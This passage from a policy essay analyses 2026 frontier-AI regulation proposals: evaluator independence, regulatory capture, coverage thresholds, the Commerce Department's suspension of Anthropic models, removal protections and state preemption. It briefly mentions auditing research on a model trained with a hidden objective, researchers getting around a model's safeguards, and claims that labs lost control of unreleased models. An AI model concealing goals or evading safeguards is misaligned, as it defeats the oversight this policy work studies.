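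Cooling-off periods deal with evaluators who hope for a job at the lab. Under AB 1405, people who had material responsibility at a company for the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can join the lab as soon as it ends. Legislators may have worried about driving people away from a small profession. But the temptation is unusually strong because labs often pay far more than evaluator firms. Cooling-off periods also don't address an evaluator firm's wish to keep its client.

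With pooled funding, all the labs pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already charge developers fees for administration, so a larger levy would require few new procedures. Labs would no longer pay evaluators directly, and the state could set a fee high enough for careful work. But if each lab can still choose who the fund pays, evaluators have the same reason to please the labs.

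Rating evaluators by accuracy would give them more reason to protect their reputations than to please their clients. But catastrophes are very rare, so a careless evaluator could go for years without an obvious failure. A regulator could test evaluators on models with known flaws. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. A regulator that ran such tests would therefore have to give every evaluator the same access, and keep changing the flaws so that evaluators could not prepare for them.

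Random assignment is the most direct way to prevent shopping, because the lab can't choose its evaluator. In the example above, it would bring the chance of clearing the dangerous model back down to 20 percent. The regulator would have to draw from evaluators with the right expertise and no ties to the lab, which might leave only one or two candidates for a subject like virology. Evaluators would also need time to learn each new lab's systems. Assigning an evaluator to a lab for two or three years would reduce how often they had to do this, and would make it harder for the lab to punish an evaluator for a critical report.

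The FRONTIER Act requires the lab to "retain" its IVO, so the Under Secretary probably could not assign one unless Congress changed the wording. The Senate voted for a similar reform in 2010, after credit-rating agencies had given top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An official board would have assigned agencies to new securities so that the issuers could not choose them. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the Commission never set up the system.

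## Would the designs shield large labs from competitors?

Many critics think the labs ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller companies more than it would hurt the labs. They argue that much of the cost of following rules is the same for companies of any size, and that a licence keeps out anyone who cannot get one. They add that established companies have most of the experts and so help to write the tests, which end up suiting their products. On this view, regulation protects the companies already in the market, much as Stigler's theory predicts.

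Soon after Altman's 2023 testimony, critics began to argue that AI regulation would shield large companies from competitors. The investor Bill Gurley, in a talk that Fortune (2023) covered that September, accused the leading companies of spreading "a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was "their biggest threat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Fortune (2023) reported in December that Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, called raising fears about open-source software a "classic regulatory capture approach". The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* was subtitled "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents".

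Some of these critics had interests of their own. Meta gave away the weights of its best models and IBM had long backed open-source software, so both stood to lose from rules that made open models harder to release, though that does not make them wrong. Their argument can also hold even if the labs are sincere. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, did not doubt that Altman's worries were genuine, but pointed out in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a startup. Lyons also thought that licensing would make companies standardise their products to meet the requirements, leaving them fewer ways to compete.

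Some evidence suggests that large companies have more influence over the tests. Only a handful of companies met to discuss the White House's unpublished testing framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that a regulator that oversees a single industry is especially easy to capture, partly because the agency and the established companies both dislike being disrupted by something new.

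The argument also depends on the rules applying to small companies, a premise its supporters often leave out. That premise was reasonable for the 2023 licensing proposals but is much less so for the 2026 proposals.

### What compliance costs

Suppose following the rules costs every company $10 million a year. That is 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget, and a company with that budget would hardly notice it. It is 50 percent of a $20 million budget, and a startup paying it might have to dismiss half its researchers or give up.

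Waiting for approval is also expensive. A startup that spends $20 million a year uses up about $5 million in 90 days and may have nothing to sell, while a large lab can keep selling its older models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires, and that startups do not.

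Some of the cost varies by company. A lab with ten models needs more tests than a lab with one, and a lab whose weights are a target for foreign spies needs better security. Penalties can also grow with the size of the company, as they would under Anthropic's proposal. But a company has to write a safety framework and hire an evaluator even if it has only one model, so the cost would still be a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one.

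If only the largest labs have to comply, the rule helps their competitors instead. Suppose a leading lab finishes a model on 1 January and has to wait 90 days before releasing it. An exempt rival three months behind finishes an equally good model on 1 April and can release it at once, so the leader loses its whole lead.

### Who is covered

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that few companies would qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would, and Meta probably would.

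The framework would exempt nearly all startups, university researchers, and companies that build products on someone else's model. It would also exempt a company that trained a very large model but had modest revenue and spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but small companies would still be exempt because of their low revenue and spending.

The table applies the main proposals to three imaginary companies. The startup spends $20 million a year on research and has trained a model using 10^24 operations. The challenger has spent $1.2 billion a year for three years and earned $10 million a year. Its best model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million to train. The large lab earns and spends tens of billions of dollars a year.

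| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Startup | Challenger | Large lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's licence, 2023 | Models above a capability or compute threshold | Only if its model is unusually capable | Probably | Yes |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, main duties | Developers over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | No | No | Yes |
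| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of danger | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework, 2026 | Over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research | No | Yes | Yes |
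| OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 | Capability threshold not specified | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |

None of the proposals with a financial threshold would affect the startup. They differ over the challenger, the company a large lab has most reason to fear. The FRONTIER Act and the main part of SB 53 would exempt it until it had substantial revenue, but Anthropic's framework would cover it because of its research spending. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars to develop.

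A company that passes Anthropic's threshold takes on all the duties at once. Besides the published reports and the outside evaluation, it has to certify every year that it follows its safety framework, run a security programme, test its own defences and set up an anonymous whistleblower channel. Anthropic would give developers six months after the law passes to start working with an evaluator, but it did not propose a similar period for companies that pass the threshold later.

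For a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, a $10 million bill would be 2 percent of revenue and is unlikely to stop it growing. If good security raised the bill to $100 million, or 20 percent of revenue, the company might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger lab. Finding an evaluator could be harder than paying for one. If the few qualified evaluators were busy with the largest labs, a newcomer could miss its evaluation, and under some versions of the proposal the agency could then block its next model. A one-year grace period and lighter duties for newly covered companies would fix most of these problems.

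The thresholds could also change. Anthropic wants an agency to review them at least once a year, with advice from industry and others, and expected that a threshold based on capability might eventually make sense. The safety argument for such a threshold is good, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. But it could cover the small companies that the present thresholds exempt, and the largest labs would be among those advising the agency on where to set it.

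### The labs' reply

In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, repeated the charge that Anthropic wanted regulatory capture. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei answered on X that Anthropic aimed for rules that would slow the frontier companies and help their smaller rivals. He pointed to the exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs and for less capable models. OpenAI took the same position in September, when Lehane wrote that safety rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should not entrench incumbents.

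The reply is correct about ordinary startups. Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing power to train and run. If a competitive model costs billions, $10 million in compliance costs is a small part of the barrier to newcomers. But the labs face their most serious competition from others, including developers of open-weight models, companies that copy the leaders cheaply, and Chinese labs. Some developers fit all three descriptions.

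#### Open-weight models

Anthropic's thresholds do not mention whether a developer releases its weights, so a small developer of open models would be exempt. A large one might find the rules much harder to satisfy than a closed lab would. Under the framework, an evaluator judges how much risk remains after accounting for the model's safeguards. A closed lab can put filters around a model and improve them later. Amodei has argued that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update the safeguards or withdraw access (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). An evaluator could therefore approve a closed model but not an equally capable open one.

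This difference may be justified because the open model is harder to control, but it would still help the closed labs. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, and Lehane wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Neither explained how a very capable open model could pass. Lehane argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. That had already become less true in July, when, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance.

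Being exempt from government review can also put a developer at a disadvantage. The White House's voluntary framework appears to exempt open-weight models, but Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". OpenAI's plan would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised evaluation. That could also put smaller labs at a disadvantage if CAISI had time to test only the largest labs' models. Letting any developer ask for an evaluation would help, provided CAISI had enough staff.

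#### Fast followers

Thresholds based on spending would benefit a company that reaches the leaders' level a few months later at a fraction of the cost, because it could stay exempt while selling a similar product.

The labs have asked for more protection against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Competitors can use it to catch up by copying abilities that were expensive to develop. Anthropic's framework would create channels for large labs to report unauthorised distillation to the government and to each other, and OpenAI has also warned against the practice. Distillation raises a safety concern because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But of everything in Anthropic's framework, the reporting channels most directly protect the labs' commercial position. Supporters of open models told Axios that if governments treat distillation as theft, they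 may end up restricting independently built open models.

#### Foreign developers

Anthropic's thresholds would cover a large Chinese lab on paper. An American agency would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets, and no court could recall weights that people had already downloaded. American labs would then bear costs that their Chinese competitors avoided. Sacks made this objection himself, saying that a new agency would handicap the United States relative to China. It sits awkwardly with the charge of capture, because a rule that slows Anthropic while Chinese open models carry on does not shield Anthropic from them. (Kahn notes that China already has some stricter rules than the United States, for example on labelling AI-generated content.)

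The answer changes if the government keeps foreign models out. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. That month Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help Chinese developers, although he did not support a blanket ban on open models. Altman has proposed an international body that would certify countries and companies and use access to markets to make them comply. Measures like these could protect American labs far more than any audit would. But many people with no stake in a lab accept the national security arguments for them, so supporting them is weak evidence of wanting protection from competitors.

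### The Civil Aeronautics Board

American airlines helped bring about a regulator that kept competitors out for forty years. In the 1930s the industry was growing but losing money, and several well-known people had died in crashes. The airlines formed a trade association, which lobbied for federal regulation. Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act in 1938, and from 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares.

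The new law entitled existing airlines to certificates, but a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service. Sixteen of the existing airlines became the "trunk" carriers, which flew the main routes. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978) reports that 79 airlines applied for trunk certificates between 1950 and the start of 1978, and that the Board granted none. Mergers meanwhile reduced the sixteen trunk carriers to ten.

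The Board often kept newcomers out by not deciding on their applications. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly across the country for $75 one way. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1976), the Board did nothing for six years and then dismissed the application as "stale". For most of the early 1970s, the Board also had an unannounced policy of not considering applications for major routes.

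Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The Board had no power over airlines that flew only within one state, and these charged much less. Senator Edward Kennedy noted in *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977) that a 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32 in 1977, while a regulated 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $56, or about 7 cents a mile compared with 14. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

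The comparison is not perfectly fair, because airlines that flew within one state chose busy routes, did not have to serve small towns and saved money on meals. But a meal cost only about $4, and these airlines also fitted more people into the same aircraft. Pacific Southwest, in California, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, carrying about 95 passengers. American Airlines put in 121 seats and filled 55 percent, carrying about 67.

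The protected airlines could not compete on price, so they competed with extra flights, free drinks and films, and their profit margins were only 3 to 4 percent. The Department of Transportation found "little evidence that regulation has actually helped the established carriers". Most of the major regulated airlines still opposed reform in 1977. Congress deregulated fares and routes the next year, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

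#### What carries over to AI

The Board exempted airlines with small aircraft from needing a certificate, and more than 200 commuter airlines had grown up under this rule by 1976. None became a trunk carrier, which required the Board's permission. An exemption for small companies therefore does not prove that a market is open, because they must also be able to grow past it. Unlike those airlines, an AI company that grew past Anthropic's threshold would not need permission to compete, though it would take on new duties.

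The most important difference is what the regulator decides. The Board decided whether the market needed another airline, and its founding law told it to promote the industry. None of the labs has proposed that an agency judge whether the world needs another AI model. A safety test is different because every company can pass it. For example, the low-fare airlines in California and Texas had to meet the same federal safety rules as everyone else and still charged half as much. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei cites as a model, is the safety regulator, not the agency that closed the market.

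A safety licence can still turn into something like the Board's certificate if the standard is vague and the agency has no deadline. World Airways never received a refusal it could easily challenge, and a startup whose application sat in a queue for a year would be in much the same position. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", a fair criticism of any design that requires a decision before release.

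### Which designs restrict entry

The 2023 licensing proposals would have restricted entry the most. A company of any size would have needed approval once its model was capable enough, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft proposed a deadline for the agency's decision. Microsoft's plan to license data centres would also have limited where a newcomer could run its models, which would have benefited the few companies that already owned large data centres.

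OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would restrict entry very little, because CAISI could not refuse a model and a developer could release it once the deadline passed. Automatic release is risky for the public, but it would have prevented the kind of delay World Airways faced. The main dangers for competitors are the blueprint's lack of a capability threshold and its rule on government purchasing.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would do little to keep competitors out. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than labs, and its thresholds would exempt even a challenger that spends heavily but earns little. Anthropic's framework is nearly as open to startups. It would be a significant but probably manageable burden for a well-funded challenger, and could be a serious barrier for a large developer of open-weight models. It would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, which would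 give newcomers some protection against favouritism.

A private standards body could become more restrictive than any of these. In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become mandatory for access to the market. The authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would also start as voluntary, so it could not keep a competitor out by itself. If Congress or large customers began to require its approval, competitors would have to pass tests written by three established labs.

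## Would the designs shield the labs from politicians?

According to Moe's theory, a lab that expects hostile politicians should want a regulator that those politicians cannot easily dismantle or use against the lab. The labs gained a reason to worry in June 2026, when the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Two days earlier, the company had published a plan with safeguards against political favouritism.

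### The June executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of new models. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together.

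The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count, based on classified tests of their abilities in cyberattack and defence. The NSA designs the process with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and the three agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

A lab that disagreed with the NSA would have little recourse. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

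OpenAI's blueprint, published the same day, would make CAISI the main evaluator. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was pleased with the order but would try to persuade Trump to move the evaluations to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). He said CAISI already had "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that labs would not know how capable a model had to be before the NSA examined it. Altman nevertheless wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

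A civilian evaluator also appeals to a lab because it can publish its methods more freely, so the lab can see why a model did badly and dispute the result. Another reason is that the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which buys AI and had already punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models. Or OpenAI may simply have preferred the evaluator it knew best. But putting the evaluator in a civilian department gives labs little protection from politicians. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline.

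### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

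At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including employees at its own offices, could use either model. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

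The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which also gives Anthropic's account. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

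Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extremely strong.

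Lutnick's legal grounds were unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code, so it is a stretch to say Anthropic has released the technology to them.

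Rozenshtein still thought the legal theory was plausible on its face, and no court settled the question before the dispute ended. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. He lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing.

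OpenAI faced this pressure too. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but within four weeks the government had decided who could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. This is close to the informal veto Zvi Mowshowitz had expected.

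### Would Anthropic's safeguards have helped?

The letter showed why equal treatment and court review might matter as safeguards, but Anthropic had already asked for both in its framework before it received the letter. A more likely reason for the requests is the Department of War's decision in February to label the company a "supply chain risk," which Anthropic was still fighting in court in June.

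| Safeguard in the June framework | What Commerce did | What the safeguard might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the remedy, or soon confirms a temporary one | Acted alone | A judge would have examined the evidence |
| The agency acts only on listed violations | Acted after Amazon's report | Amazon would not qualify as an independent evaluator, because it has a stake in Anthropic |
| Equally capable models face the same standard | Restricted only Anthropic's models | Anthropic could have used its tests of rival models in court |
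| A lab can challenge a remedy quickly | Offered no special procedure | Anthropic might have had a hearing within days |

The equal-treatment rule might not have helped much. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the government could have replied that no comparable model existed. Anthropic would then have had to argue about what Fable could do with its safeguards in place.

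There was evidence of unequal treatment. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the action against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also found it unclear why the government had singled out one company. But Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act, and they lifted the restrictions within three weeks, which suggests they were not trying to destroy the company.

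A larger gap in the framework is that its safeguards would bind the new AI agency but not Commerce, which would keep its export powers and could send the same letter again. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export control law from the usual rules on court review of agencies, so a lab has fewer grounds to sue.

Anthropic's October draft would have closed this gap by barring every other agency from suspending a model. That clause would do more to prevent a repeat of June than anything in the framework, and it is the best evidence that Anthropic was designing a regulator to protect itself from the government. If Amazon's discovery had been as dangerous as Sacks said, that protection could have caused serious harm.

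OpenAI asked for predictability instead. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published two weeks after the restrictions ended, OpenAI noted that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework. Lehane wanted a "consistent and repeatable approach" and warned against "an undefined federal process". He did not ask for a right to sue. OpenAI had less need of one, since it had not received a letter from the government and was on better terms with the White House.

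### Who could dismiss the regulator?

Fixed terms for an agency's leaders, limits on removing them and a balance between the parties are the traditional ways to keep it independent of politicians. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for any of these in June. Microsoft didn't ask for them in 2023 either, although it wanted an independent agency.

This counts against the simplest version of the idea that the labs want protection from future governments. Anthropic did look for protection, but it put judges and private evaluators between itself and the agency. The private standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would go further, since no president could dismiss its leaders. (The labs presumably could.)

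The labs' lawyers may also have expected that limits on removal would soon offer no protection. The Supreme Court had already let Trump remove members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Trade Commission while they challenged their dismissals in court. In December 2025 it heard arguments on whether to overturn the 1935 precedent that protected such officials, and it overturned it on 29 June 2026.

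### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves possible

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific reasons. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. Executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

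Anthropic's proposed agency would bring lawsuits against labs, so Congress probably could not protect the agency's leaders from dismissal even if Anthropic asked. The same is true of the independent commission that Senator Welch wanted in 2023. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, kept their protection in a separate ruling that day, but an AI agency lacks the history behind that ruling. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Court relied on the independence of the early national banks and on the danger of political control over money.

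Congress still has weaker tools. It can require Senate confirmation, set procedures the agency has to follow, or require a minimum number of members or more than a simple majority for the agency to act. Suppose it creates a five-member AI commission with no more than three members from one party, and requires four votes to block a model. A president with three allies on the commission would still need one opponent's vote, which would protect a lab from a political attack. But the president could also dismiss both opponents, leaving only three members and a commission that could not block any model.

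Courts may strike down even these tools. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the ruling invites challenges to party limits, qualifications and minimum attendance rules. The future of party limits is an open question, according to the National Law Review. Without the party limit in the example, a president could fill all five seats with allies if the Senate confirmed them.

The ruling also left open how far Congress can protect junior officials appointed by a department head from being fired. CAISI's director might be one of them. But the Court's earlier cases allowed this protection only for officials with limited duties and no power over policy, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to write standards and certify assessors.

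A body that only advises Congress could probably be more independent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already has a fifteen-year term. A similar office could test models and report its findings, while an agency under the president enforced the labs' duty to submit models for testing. This would suit OpenAI's proposed evaluator, which has no veto, quite well, but OpenAI put it in the executive branch.

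The ruling does not apply to state governments. California and New York can still give their regulators fixed terms if their own constitutions allow it, although neither has done so for AI. Broad federal preemption would therefore displace the only AI regulators that legislators can still protect this way.

### Preemption and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". States pass similar safety laws first, and Congress then replaces them with one national law based on them. OpenAI wants states to stay active in other areas, such as child protection and electricity policy. Anthropic would also accept some preemption of state law, but on much narrower terms.

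| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When may Congress displace state law? | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only with federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's framework |
| Which state laws would go? | Those that regulate the same frontier safety risks | Those on functions Congress expressly takes over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators |
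| What happens in a doubtful case? | Not specified | The state keeps its authority |
| What about lawsuits under state law? | No blanket protection for labs, but no promise that state claims survive | They survive outside those functions, and following federal law is not a defence in itself |
| What should states do until then? | Pass laws that mirror one another | Legislate as they choose |

Neither company mentions state attorneys general, who enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI's plan would end most of their work under those laws, because the laws cover the same risks as the federal framework. Congress could let them enforce the federal law instead, as the FRONTIER Act would for its compliance audits. Under Anthropic's plan, they could no longer bring cases about testing and reporting once Congress had taken over those subjects. They could still sue a lab under general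 state laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

The two plans differ more over future laws. Suppose Congress passes a law on testing and incident reports, and California later requires labs to carry insurance against catastrophes. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal law would probably override California's, because both regulate the same risks. Under Anthropic's plan, California's law would stand, because Congress had not expressly taken over the regulation of insurance.

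OpenAI wanted to restrain the states even before Congress acted. In July Lehane warned states against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that make their laws diverge. He also said they should not manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. There is a good argument for this, since few states could hire enough experts or see classified evidence. But a state that followed his advice could not experiment with a stronger design, and such experiments are much of the value of letting states go first.

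Broad preemption would protect labs from fifty state legislatures and from attorneys general who want publicity before an election, but it would leave them more exposed to whoever controls the federal government. That probably suits OpenAI better than Anthropic, given how the federal government had treated each of them. State laws could not have protected Anthropic from Lutnick's letter, but they would still bind its rivals if a president friendly to those rivals chose not to regulate them.

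Anthropic's October draft did not strictly follow the company's own conditions. It would have limited state laws while giving the federal government only a fairly weak power to block models.

The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have preempted certain state laws only temporarily, as Pillsbury noted, so Congress would have had to revisit the question. A lab that wanted lasting protection would dislike that, though one confident of a good federal law could accept it. xAI instead sued to overturn Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on its side.

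### Why OpenAI wanted a law before Congress adjourned

On 9 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections, OpenAI called for Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Republicans controlled both houses at the time. Democrats won both in November and will take control in January 2027.

A lab might well prefer to settle its regulator's design early. The first version of an agency tends to last, so a law passed in the autumn could have left the next Congress with OpenAI's preferred terms, including preemption and an evaluator that cannot block a release. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the talks could lead to the industry policing itself. If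 Democrats thought the likely bill too weak, OpenAI had a reason to want it passed before they took control.

The other explanation is the summer's incidents, which would account for the new duties that OpenAI wanted Congress to impose on labs like itself and for its new support for several state bills. That support would be odd if the company only wanted to get rid of state laws. In July, with the election already scheduled, Lehane had called a federal framework "essential" but set no deadline for it.

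The incidents probably explain the urgency and the new duties. They do not explain the rest of the design, because OpenAI had proposed preemption and an evaluator without a veto in early June, before most of the incidents became public. Public anger may have mattered as much as alarm inside the companies. A company facing public anger can expect regulation, and it has more influence over a bill it supports.

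Passing the law sooner would have given OpenAI only partial protection. The election changed who writes the law, but Trump will appoint the officials who carry it out until January 2029, whichever Congress passes it, and the next president could replace them all. A lab worried about that would care more about written limits on the agency's powers than about when Congress votes, and OpenAI asked for few such limits beyond the ban on blocking.

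### The Senate talks and the Clayton task force

According to the last reports, the Senate talks were on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic, which did not want Commerce to have a continuing power to seek court orders. After June, the company had good reason to distrust that department, even with a judge involved. Any bill the senators introduce before the session ends in early January will have very little time to pass. After that, they will have to start again in a Democratic-controlled Senate, where some members may want a stronger regulator and others may be reluctant to give Trump's officials more power.

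The executive branch has moved faster, without a new law. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force on AI. It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In late October it was still shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

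The task force also oversees the White House accord. The labs' planned standards authority would follow the model of FINRA, which Clayton knows from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, FINRA's supervisor. But the president can dismiss him at any time, and Trump or a successor could close the task force without Congress's approval.

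## Would the designs protect the public?

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the AI legislation then under negotiation. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, also signed the letter and published it. The signatories had three demands, which they called the minimum for a federal law:

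- The government, and not AI companies, sets binding safety standards.
- Labs must undergo independent audits.
- Federal law is a floor, and states may pass stricter rules.

They argued that labs had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. ARI had made a more specific complaint about the labs' safety commitments, which the labs write themselves and can change at any time. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it wrote that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years.

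A government that sets standards can also fail the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, so a central regulator would face pressure from many groups besides the labs. It might hold back a useful medical model to protect doctors' income, for example. This is less likely if the law limits the regulator to catastrophic risks, as ARI's design mostly does.

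### ARI's framework

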